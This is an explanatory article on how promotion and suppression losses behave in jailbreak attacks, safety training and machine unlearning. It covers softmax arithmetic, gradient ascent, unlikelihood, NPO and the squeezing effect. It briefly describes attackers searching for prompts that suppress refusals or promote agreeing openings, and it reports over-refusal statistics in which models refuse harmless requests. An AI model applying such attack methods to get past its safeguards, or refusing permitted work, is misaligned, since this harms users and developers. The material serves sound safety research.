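# Suppressing unwanted outputs versus promoting wanted ones in attacks and safety training

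## Two ways to change what a language model says

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible continuation and then picking from the likely ones. Its output can be changed by raising the probability of a wanted output or lowering the probability of an unwanted one. Attackers do both to get a model to carry out harmful requests that it would normally refuse (a "jailbreak"). Developers do both in safety training to make the model refuse such requests reliably. A loss that raises the probability of a chosen output is a *promotion objective*, and a loss that lowers it is a *suppression objective*. The two behave quite differently, mostly because of simple arithmetic about probabilities, even though they look like one operation with the sign flipped.

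### Tokens, probabilities and losses

Models read and write *tokens*. A token is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. In an example vocabulary from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is a single token, while "bestest" is several.

Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The *softmax* function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

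$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

This gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08, which sum to one. The model picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text and repeats.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "all" has a probability of .44, and "the" has a probability of .77 after "all", then "all the" has a probability of about .34. The product shrinks with every token, so any one exact paragraph is extremely improbable. The same content usually has an enormous number of possible wordings. This matters especially for suppression, because making one wording of a harmful answer less likely may not affect the others.

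A *loss function* expresses the trainer's aim as a number, where lower is better. Training computes how the loss would change with each of the model's internal parameters, its *weights*, and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it. The standard loss for language models is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct next token. If the correct word is "that" and the model gives it a probability of 0.08, the loss is 2.53; if training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11. Ordinary training on text therefore promotes wanted outputs, and so does the next stage, in which developers train the model on example instructions with good responses. Suppression usually comes later, when, as Jurafsky and Martin describe, people mark one of two answers as accepted and the other as rejected, and training favours the first over the second. The crudest way to suppress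 an output is to train the model to increase the standard loss on that output, which researchers call *gradient ascent*.

### Attackers and defenders

| | Promote an output | Suppress an output |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** (changes the input) | Search for a wording of a harmful request that makes an agreeing first sentence more probable | Search for a wording that makes a refusal less probable |
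| **Defender** (changes the weights) | Train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals | Train the model to give a known harmful answer a lower probability |

A single loss function can promote some outputs and suppress others. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a safety training method with a "toward loss", which promotes a fixed refusal, and an "away loss", which suppresses the text an attacker is trying to get.

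The rows of the table differ as much as the columns do. Write $L(x, \theta)$ for the loss that a prompt $x$ gives on a model with weights $\theta$. The attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and looks for an $x$ that makes the loss small. One such $x$ is enough, the attacker can check whether it worked, and if the search goes too far it has spoiled one reply. The defender looks for a $\theta$ that makes the loss small on average over the training prompts, and then has to live with that $\theta$ on prompts nobody has written yet. Every user's request goes through the same weights, so a defender who overshoots damages the model for everybody. (Some attackers can also retrain a model, if they have its weights or access to a fine-tuning service. That is a different problem, and the table leaves it out.)

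Researchers drew this distinction for image classifiers before they drew it for language models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a *targeted* adversarial example as a slightly altered image that the classifier assigns to a class the attacker chose, and an *untargeted* one as an altered image that it assigns to any wrong class. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) points out that only lowering the probability of the correct class can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, whereas raising the probability of a specific wrong class can make the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane.

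### Why suppression is not promotion in reverse

In the four-word example, a trainer might suppress "all" by lowering its probability from .44 to .04. The other three words must then gain .40 between them. If they share it in proportion to their original probabilities, "the" rises to about .57, "your" to .26 and "that" to .14. But "that" could also take the whole .40 and rise to .48, and a loss that depends only on the probability of "all" would have the same value. Promoting a word constrains the other probabilities much more. If the trainer raises "that" to .96, the other three words share only .04, so it hardly matters how they divide it.

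Raising a token's probability to one determines the entire distribution, but lowering it to zero leaves the remaining probability to be divided among tens of thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary. How it is divided depends on the model and the training method. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, shows that gradient ascent moves most of the probability to whichever other output was already the most probable. Whether this helps safety training depends on that output, which might be a refusal or the same harmful answer in other words.

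Promotion has limits too, because it specifies the reply only for the training prompts and can leave the model's ability to produce the old answer largely intact. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trained a model to reply "I don't know" to certain questions. The model also began replying "I don't know" to similar questions that it should have kept answering, yet the probability of the correct answers hardly changed. They measured this probability by giving the model the correct earlier words at each step, so training probably changed how the model begins a reply but had little effect on what follows once a reply has begun some other way.

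### Graceful failure and generalisation

No objective produces exactly what its author wanted, so there are two questions to ask about each. The first is about *graceful failure*: what does the model output when the objective falls short, or when training pushes it too far? If refusal training raises the chance of a refusal from 10% to 70%, the other 30% of responses will mostly be what the model would have said before. If the training goes too far, the model also refuses harmless requests, though in readable sentences. When suppression falls short, the model can usually still reword the unwanted answer, and when it goes too far, the model's text can become incoherent.

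The second, *generalisation*, is how far the effect extends. A safety trainer wants it to extend to harmful requests that were not in the training data and to attacks that nobody had tried, but not to harmless requests.

*Machine unlearning*, which tries to make a trained model stop producing particular material such as private facts, allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. Yuan and colleagues divide its methods by whether they specify a replacement answer. They tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, forget what it had memorised about 20 real people. They measured how well it forgot, how well it still answered questions about other people, and how it did on five tests of general ability. The methods in the first four rows for trained models below also trained on answers the model should keep.

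| Training | Forgetting | Questions about other people | Average of five ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent (suppression) | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Negative preference optimization, a gentler suppression loss | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| "I don't know" (promotion) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| "I don't know" plus a penalty for using it on other people | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

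Gradient ascent reduced the model's general ability by about a third, and its score on grade-school arithmetic fell from 0.76 to 0.27. Training on "I don't know" left arithmetic almost unchanged, at 0.75, but the model stopped answering questions about people it was supposed to remember. Its score of zero on those questions overstates the failure a little, because the score is a harmonic mean of several measures and a single measure near zero pulls it down sharply. In this experiment, suppression failed mainly by damaging the model's general ability, while promotion failed mainly because "I don't know" spread to questions the model should still have answered.

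The maximum-entropy row would be the most informative, I think, if it weren't for a confound. This loss pushes the model toward giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability on the material it should forget. It specifies where the probability goes without naming an answer, and it did far less damage than the other two ways of forgetting without a replacement. That fits the idea that the damage comes from leaving the probability's destination open. However, the maximum-entropy loss also has a lowest possible value, while gradient ascent can continue indefinitely. This could also explain the difference in damage, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

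Failed suppression is easy to recognise in individual replies. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on invented authors, one model trained with gradient ascent correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then kept repeating the word "work". When asked for the name of an author it had been trained to forget, a model trained with negative preference optimization confidently gave a different name. Even perfect suppression might not have prevented such false answers. The researchers also trained a comparison model on data that never mentioned these authors, and GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers about them as hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions.

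Something similar happens without training. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes experiments that tried to replace one answer with another by altering a model's internal features as it ran. In all four subject areas, the most common result was that the model gave neither answer and produced generic or incoherent text instead, which happened in 36% to 66% of cases.

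Suppression can generalise too narrowly and too broadly at once. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that after a language model unlearned a single example, it could still answer similar questions with text close to the original answers. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that most unlearning methods suppress every word of an unwanted answer, including common words that the model needs elsewhere. The choice of examples matters as much as the loss function. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied the more realistic case in which someone asks for a model to stop reproducing a song or a book, but nobody knows which training documents are responsible. When they used a search to collect the examples to forget, the methods they tested did not suppress the target selectively.

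Promoting an output for some requests also promotes it for similar ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes how safety training also makes models refuse harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones. Refusals carry over to new harmful requests because these resemble the old ones in some way, but harmless requests can share that resemblance. Separately, Mazeika and colleagues found that their training helped less against attacks unlike the one they had trained on.

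### How researchers measure the results

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model carries out the harmful request. For $N$ attempts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(x'_i, y)$$

where $x'_i$ is the model's reply, $y$ is the harmful behaviour, and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for stock refusal phrases, and the choice can change the result completely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged harmful requests several times appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers themselves, the figure was 50%, and an informal manual review put it at 42%. A phrase search is an especially bad judge of attacks that suppress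 refusals, since it counts the absence of a refusal as success even if the reply is nonsense.

Even with a good judge, rates from different studies often aren't comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures those quantities validly. A method scored on its best result from many tries will look stronger than one that gets a single try, even if it is no better. Mazeika and colleagues found that even the number of tokens the model generates before the check could change a phrase-matching ASR by up to 30%.

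*Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. One well-known test, XSTest, includes requests with words that sound dangerous but are innocent in context. Phrase matching is also unreliable here, and can overestimate or underestimate refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a mixture of harmless, harmful and controversial prompts, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with a judged rate of 20.9%, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, phrase matching gave 7.0%, compared with a judged 11.5%. A commercial product also has filters around the model. On a hard over-refusal test, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5 and the model itself refused only another 6.2%, so most of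 the combined figure was not due to the model's training.

The remaining measures check whether the model still works. *Perplexity* is the inverse of the probability a model assigns to a test text, adjusted for length:

$$\text{Perplexity}(w_{1:n}) = P(w_{1:n})^{-1/n}$$

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a sharp rise on ordinary text after safety training is a sign that the training damaged the model. Comparisons are most reliable between models that divide text into tokens the same way, as one model normally does before and after training.

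General-ability benchmarks include MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores general knowledge and conversation. But a benchmark can miss damage that any reader would notice. The reply that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated "work" got a perfect score on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

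## Where the probability goes when an output is pushed down

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and negative preference optimization (NPO) all lower the probability of an unwanted output. On a single token, they change the model's scores in the same direction and proportions, and differ only in the size of the change.

### Four losses on one token

The calculation is much simpler if we pretend that training adjusts the logits directly, rather than the weights that produce them. The *gradient* of a loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. A training step subtracts from each logit its gradient times a chosen *step size*.

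Let $y$ be the token that the loss concerns, $z_y$ its logit and $p$ its probability, and let $p_j$ be the probability of any other token $j$. From the softmax, $\log p = z_y - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_j} = -p_j$$

Ordinary likelihood training minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target token $y$. With a step size of 1, it raises the logit of $y$ by $1-p$ and lowers every other logit by that token's probability. Gradient ascent on the same loss minimises $\log p$, so it does the reverse.

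*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a different suppression loss, $-\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z_y$ is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient with respect to $z_y$ is $p$. The gradient with respect to another token's logit $z_j$ is $-p_j\,p/(1-p)$. Both equal the corresponding gradient-ascent gradients multiplied by $p/(1-p)$.

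NPO, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Negative Preference Optimization*, compares the current probability with the probability under a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before training. If $r$ is the first divided by the second, the loss on one example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a positive number that the trainer chooses. Differentiating with respect to $\log p$ gives a weight

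$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

and the NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $w$.

| Loss | Change to the logit of $y$ | Change to another logit $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, $-\log p$ | $+(1-p)$ | $-p_j$ |
| Gradient ascent, $\log p$ | $-(1-p)$ | $+p_j$ |
| Unlikelihood, $-\log(1-p)$ | $-p$ | $+p_j\,p/(1-p)$ |
| NPO | $-w(1-p)$ | $+w\,p_j$ |

In exact arithmetic, the push that unlikelihood training gives to other tokens is bounded, even though it includes the factor $p/(1-p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. No other token can have a probability above $1-p$, so no other token's logit can rise by more than $p$ in a step of size 1. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes instability in unlikelihood training to this push.

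### When the push fades

Gradient ascent lowers a token's logit only slightly when the model is sure of the token, and lowers it more as the token becomes less likely. At $p = 0.001$, when almost no probability is left to remove, it still lowers the logit by 0.999, compared with 0.001 for unlikelihood. The table below adds NPO for a token whose reference probability was 0.9.

| Current $p$ | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
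|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

Unlikelihood is actually the harsher of the first two whenever $p$ is above one half. It fades later, as the token becomes rare.

$\beta$ determines how much NPO fades. When an output has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability, $r = 0.01$ and the weight is about 0.02 for $\beta = 1$ but 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$. The weight is larger for $\beta = 0.1$ because raising a number to a small power brings it close to 1, so $0.01^{0.1}$ is about 0.63. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any fixed $r$, the weight approaches $2/(1+1) = 1$, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the gradient and, after subtracting a constant, for the loss.

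They also proved, for a simplified classification problem, that gradient ascent moves a model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The logarithm arises because NPO's push fades as the output becomes less likely. If suppression has lowered an output's log-probability by $d$, then $r = e^{-d}$, and once $d$ is large the push is roughly $2e^{-\beta d}$. At that rate, $d$ grows like $\frac{1}{\beta}\log t$ after $t$ steps. Training ten times as long therefore moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but adds only a fixed distance under NPO. This is the main argument for expecting NPO to cause *collapse*, the loss of general ability or coherent text, much later than gradient ascent does.

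For an answer of many tokens, $r$ is the ratio for the whole answer, and every token shares one weight. If each of 50 tokens has 90% of its reference probability, the whole answer has about 0.5% of its reference probability. With $\beta = 1$ the weight is 0.01, so training nearly stops although no single token has changed much. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.74. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* that one deeply suppressed token can stop training from pushing down all the others.

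Fading may also leave the unwanted answer easy to recover. Yin and colleagues applied fourteen unlearning methods to TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, then retrained each model on twenty of the examples it was supposed to have forgotten. Every model also recovered much of the other forgotten material. They explain this through the *retain loss*, the ordinary training on examples the model should keep. About 44% of the adjacent word pairs in the forgotten questions and answers also occurred in the retained ones, so the retain loss partly reinforces the forgotten answers. Once a fading loss has made a token unlikely, it pushes too weakly to overcome that reinforcement.

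This can't be the whole explanation, because some of the fourteen methods have a push that doesn't fade, and nearly all of them stopped in the same range. But when the researchers added a term that keeps pushing until the token ranks below where a model that never saw the material would put it, recovery after retraining fell from 0.41 to 0.18 on a measure of word overlap. The added term usually reduced general ability too, from 0.30 to 0.21 for NPO on the smallest model.

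### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has only four possible answers to a harmful request, each a single token. It gives the harmful answer with probability 0.60, a partly harmful answer with 0.25, a refusal with 0.10 and nonsense with 0.05. A trainer can either push down the harmful answer or push up the refusal, with a step size of 1 on the logits.

Gradient ascent lowers the harmful answer's logit by 0.40 and raises the other three by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its logit change gives 0.402, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.053. Dividing these by their sum, 0.886, gives the new probabilities in the second row below.

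| | Harmful | Partly harmful | Refusal | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **After one step** | | | | |
| Gradient ascent, or NPO | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Promoting the refusal | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| **After five steps** | | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| NPO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
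| Unlikelihood | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Promoting the refusal | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

One step of unlikelihood makes the partly harmful answer the most likely, because the step is 1.5 times as long as a gradient-ascent step in the same direction. The multiplier is $p/(1-p)$, which equals 1.5 at $p = 0.60$. A second step of gradient ascent also makes the partly harmful answer the most likely. NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's, because the model and its reference are still identical and the weight is 1.

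By the fifth step, gradient ascent has almost eliminated the harmful answer, but the refusal is also less probable than at the start. Unlikelihood and NPO shift probability to the same outputs more slowly. Their gradients fade as the harmful answer becomes less probable, which limits how far they suppress it but doesn't direct the probability to better outputs.

Promoting the refusal removes less of the harmful answer over five steps than gradient ascent or NPO does. It does, however, reduce the partly harmful answer too, which the trainer never mentioned. (Nonsense gains slightly in the first step and then falls.)

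Welleck and colleagues combined unlikelihood with ordinary likelihood training, which moves some of the freed probability to the wanted output. In the example, one step that applies unlikelihood to the harmful answer and likelihood to the refusal gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.06. The refusal is narrowly ahead, but the partly harmful answer still gains. This agrees with their analysis of the combined gradient. When the two losses have equal weight, the logits of all tokens other than the wanted and unwanted ones rise if the unwanted token's probability is above one half, and fall if it is below.

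In a simpler account, the remaining outputs share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) uses this account to explain why suppressing a word tends to bring up a synonym, assuming that training leaves the gaps between the other logits unchanged. The conclusion is sound, but the assumption understates the problem because gradient ascent raises each of the other logits in proportion to its own probability, which widens the gaps. After the five steps of gradient ascent, proportional sharing would leave the partly harmful answer at 0.62 and the refusal at 0.25, but the actual figures are 0.93 and 0.045.

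### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an output that was already unlikely can also lower the probability of outputs that the trainer wasn't trying to suppress. In the same example, suppose the trainer applies one step of gradient ascent to the nonsense answer. Nonsense falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the partly harmful answer from 0.25 to 0.21 and the refusal from 0.10 to 0.07, while the harmful answer rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Nonsense lost less than 0.04, so most of the harmful answer's gain of 0.11 came from the partly harmful answer and the refusal.

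Pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to the output that is already most likely, and takes it from nearly all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

A little algebra shows when this happens. For a small step of gradient ascent on $y$, the log-probability of another output $i$ changes in proportion to

$$p_i + p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$$

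The last term is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same output. It is close to 1 when the model almost always gives the same output and close to 0 when its probability is spread over many. Another output gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the suppressed output exceeds this term.

In the example, an output gains probability if its own probability plus $p_y$ exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities, which starts at 0.435. When the trainer suppresses the harmful answer, $p_y$ alone is 0.60, so all three other outputs gain. When the trainer suppresses nonsense, $p_y$ is 0.05. The harmful answer then gains because its total of 0.65 exceeds the threshold, while the partly harmful answer, at 0.30, and the refusal, at 0.15, both lose. Unlikelihood and NPO have the same threshold because they only rescale the gradient.

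Ren and Sutherland proved for a simple classifier that the suppressed class always loses probability and the most probable of the other classes always gains. They then tested suppression with 50 classes. When all the classes were about equally likely, suppressing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. In a second test, the classifier favoured classes 5 to 11, and class 11 most of all. Suppressing class 11 moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10. Suppressing class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, sharply raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was more pronounced with 1,000 classes, and language models have much larger vocabularies.

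Squeezing can help a safety trainer when the most likely output is a refusal. Suppose the probabilities in the example were 0.60 for the refusal, 0.25 for the partly harmful answer, 0.10 for the harmful answer and 0.05 for nonsense. One step of gradient ascent on the harmful answer would raise the refusal to 0.73 and lower the partly harmful answer to 0.21.

The evidence from language models comes mostly from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected one. The preferred answer often becomes less probable during DPO, an effect called likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland found that every kind of answer they tracked was losing probability, including rephrasings and unrelated sentences. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model the preferred answer and recorded the probability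 of the model's top-rated next token at each position. The total log-probability of these top-rated tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data).

They also tested the squeezing explanation by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The answers the model already favoured then gained less probability, and other answers lost it more slowly, as the explanation predicts.

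Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The log-probability of the model's most probable answers rose by 5.85, while that of preferred answers fell by 11.90, rejected answers by 26.35 and other answers by 24.76. A fall of 11.90 makes an answer about 150,000 times less probable. Ren and Sutherland's remedy worked less well for them, reducing the damage to unrelated responses but still leaving preferred answers with a fall of 12.20.

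Their own remedy was to weaken the downward push on a rejected answer as that answer became less probable. With it, the preferred answers gained about 1.2 instead of losing 11.90. The gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less than under plain DPO, which they argue is an acceptable trade-off.

This also shows a weakness in how NPO fades its push. NPO compares an output's probability with its value before training, so an answer that starts at 0.001 has an initial weight of 1 and gets the full push of 0.999. In the example, a first NPO step on nonsense would squeeze the probabilities exactly as gradient ascent does. Unlikelihood would leave them at 0.61, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, almost where they began. The difference probably matters little for unlearning, where the model has usually memorised the unwanted text and gives it a high probability. It could matter a good deal in safety training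 if the harmful examples come from people or other models, since the model being trained may never have been likely to write them.

### What one token leaves out

A real model has no separate dial for each logit. The same weights produce the logits for every prompt and every position, so a push in one place moves many others. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one small training step, on an example $u$, as

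$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u)$$

Here $o$ is any other prompt and partial answer, the left-hand side is the change in the log-probabilities of every next token after it, and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of logit gradients derived above, and $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for probabilities summing to one. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a change in the weights that moves the logits at $u$ also moves them at $o$. The worked example assumes that $\mathcal{K}$ leaves the push unchanged at $u$ and is zero everywhere else.

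In practice $\mathcal{K}$ is large for examples the model processes in similar ways. When a small network was learning to recognise handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9. In language models, training on the preferred answer to one question raised the probability of giving that answer to a different question. Suppression during DPO also spread from the rejected answer to rephrasings that weren't in the training data, though their probability fell more slowly.

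Pushing down one wording also pushes down its neighbours, which should make suppression work better than the worked example suggests. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that some rewordings become more probable. They had a model produce a range of answers to TOFU questions, grouped the answers by probability and tracked each group during unlearning. The most probable group was also closest in meaning to the suppressed answers. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised this group's probability. Gradient ascent later degraded the whole model, while under NPO the group's probability stayed high.

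One of their NPO models originally answered that an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Unlearning cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, which is successful forgetting by the usual measures, but the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

The two findings may be compatible, because the rewordings came from different sources. ChatGPT wrote the ones Ren and Sutherland used, and the models they studied gave those low probabilities. Li and colleagues' answers came from the model itself, and the ones that gained probability were already its most probable. The training losses also differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it fits the idea that a rewording escapes suppression if the model already gives it a high enough probability. Following the same logic, Li and colleagues' remedy suppresses the model's own most probable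 alternatives along with the original answer, and this kept the high-probability group from rising.

Shared weights are probably also why prolonged gradient ascent ends in gibberish. That would never happen in the worked example, where more steps would only bring the partly harmful answer closer to certainty. *ReLearn* (2025) describes two stages in a version of Llama 2. Suppressing the top token first made the runner-up most likely, as in the example, but continued gradient ascent scattered the probability over random tokens. Unlearning data contains many answers, so a token that gains probability at one position may well be suppressed at another. Gradient ascent also pushes almost as hard on a token whose probability is already near zero, so it keeps changing weights that the model needs for everything else it writes.

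The length of an answer also matters. Gradient ascent adds up a separate push at each token, but an unlikelihood loss can take $p$ to be the probability of either one token or the whole string. If fifty tokens each have a probability of 0.8, the string has a probability of about 0.00001. The factor $p/(1-p)$ in the unlikelihood push is 4 for each token if the loss is applied token by token, but about 0.00001 if it is applied to the whole string. The whole-string loss then has almost no effect, which is a problem for the away loss in adversarial training.

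## Unlikelihood training and negative sampling in text generation

Most of the evidence on unlikelihood training comes from attempts to fix repetitive, dull or rude text, usually in models far smaller than today's chatbots. Negative sampling, an older technique, also trains on negative examples and shares part of the same formula. But its negative examples are random words rather than mistakes, so its results don't apply to unlikelihood training.

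### Random negatives and known faults

Negative sampling comes from word2vec, a method that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) based on the words that tend to appear near it. The model learns by predicting a word's neighbours. A softmax would need a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step, and Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, points out that there may be millions of them. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) avoids this by drawing $k$ random words for each real neighbour and training the model to tell the real one from the random ones. If $s(w,c)$ is the score for word $w$ appearing near word $c$, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the loss is

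$$-\log \sigma(s(w,c)) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-s(w_i,c))$$

Since $\sigma(-s) = 1 - \sigma(s)$, each term in the sum has the form of an unlikelihood loss on a random word.

A word drawn at random as a negative can also be a real neighbour, and common words are often both. Training lowers a word's score when it is a negative and raises it when it is a real neighbour, and the two effects balance when the score equals $\log \frac{P(w \mid c)}{k P_n(w)}$. Here $P(w \mid c)$ is how often $w$ really appears near $c$, and $P_n(w)$ is how often $w$ is drawn as a negative. The negatives therefore help the model learn how words are really distributed.

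*Noise-contrastive estimation*, the method that negative sampling simplifies, also uses the numerical value of $P_n$, which lets the score itself estimate $\log P(w \mid c)$. Dyer argues that this makes it a general way to fit a model, with a bias that vanishes as the data grow, while negative sampling is good for learning word vectors but isn't a general-purpose estimator. Ma and Collins (2018) showed in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that, for models that predict a word from its context, ranking the real word against the random ones recovers the right parameters under weaker assumptions than classifying each word separately.

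Unlikelihood training is deliberately biased. Suppose a word that has already appeared in a passage comes next 20% of the time, and the trainer treats it as the only negative whenever a different word comes next. With equal weights on likelihood and unlikelihood, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of about 11%, which halves its odds from 1:4 to 1:8.

The other difference is that word2vec's scores have no fixed total, so pushing one word down doesn't push any other up. Under a softmax, probability taken from one word goes to others. Word2vec's success with random negatives is therefore no evidence that pushing down chosen outputs is safe in a language model, and collapse under gradient ascent is no evidence against negative sampling. He and Glass (2019) made the same distinction in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They wrote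 that word2vec's negatives are usually random and keep the training from being trivial, while theirs were examples of a particular fault they wanted to correct.

### Repetition

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. In one of their tests, a model's continuation listed several languages, reached "Portuguese" and then repeated that word indefinitely. They thought this happened because ordinary likelihood training gives too much probability to frequent and repeated words.

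The unlikelihood loss has two versions. The token-level version trains on human-written text and, at each position, lowers the probability of every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. It needs no labels, but it never trains the model on its own repetitive output. The sequence-level version gives the model 50 words of a Wikipedia article, has it write 100 more, and lowers the probability of any word in a sequence that repeats one the model has already written. It took only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the original loss.

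The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were repeats. "Greedy" means always picking the most probable next word. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one it finds.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Distinct words, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 9,500 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 11,700 | 26.91 |
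| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | | 19,800 | |

Training on the model's own repetitive output helped much more than training on human text, and didn't raise perplexity. The token-level version raised it slightly, as expected from a loss that makes repeated words less likely than they are in human writing.

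Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary one in 82% of comparisons. Other methods reduce loops without retraining, such as drawing words at random from the most probable ones or blocking repeated sequences. When the ordinary model used these methods, crowdworkers preferred the new model in only 59% and 60% of comparisons, respectively, and neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model more often, in 83% and 74% of comparisons.

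Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, combined unlikelihood training with a reinforcement-learning reward for not repeating. In a small GPT-2 model, this cut repetition under greedy decoding from 5.6% with unlikelihood alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%, at about the same perplexity. They used a reward because some faults have no obvious word whose probability should be lowered. For instance, a classifier may score a whole passage as toxic without identifying the words responsible.

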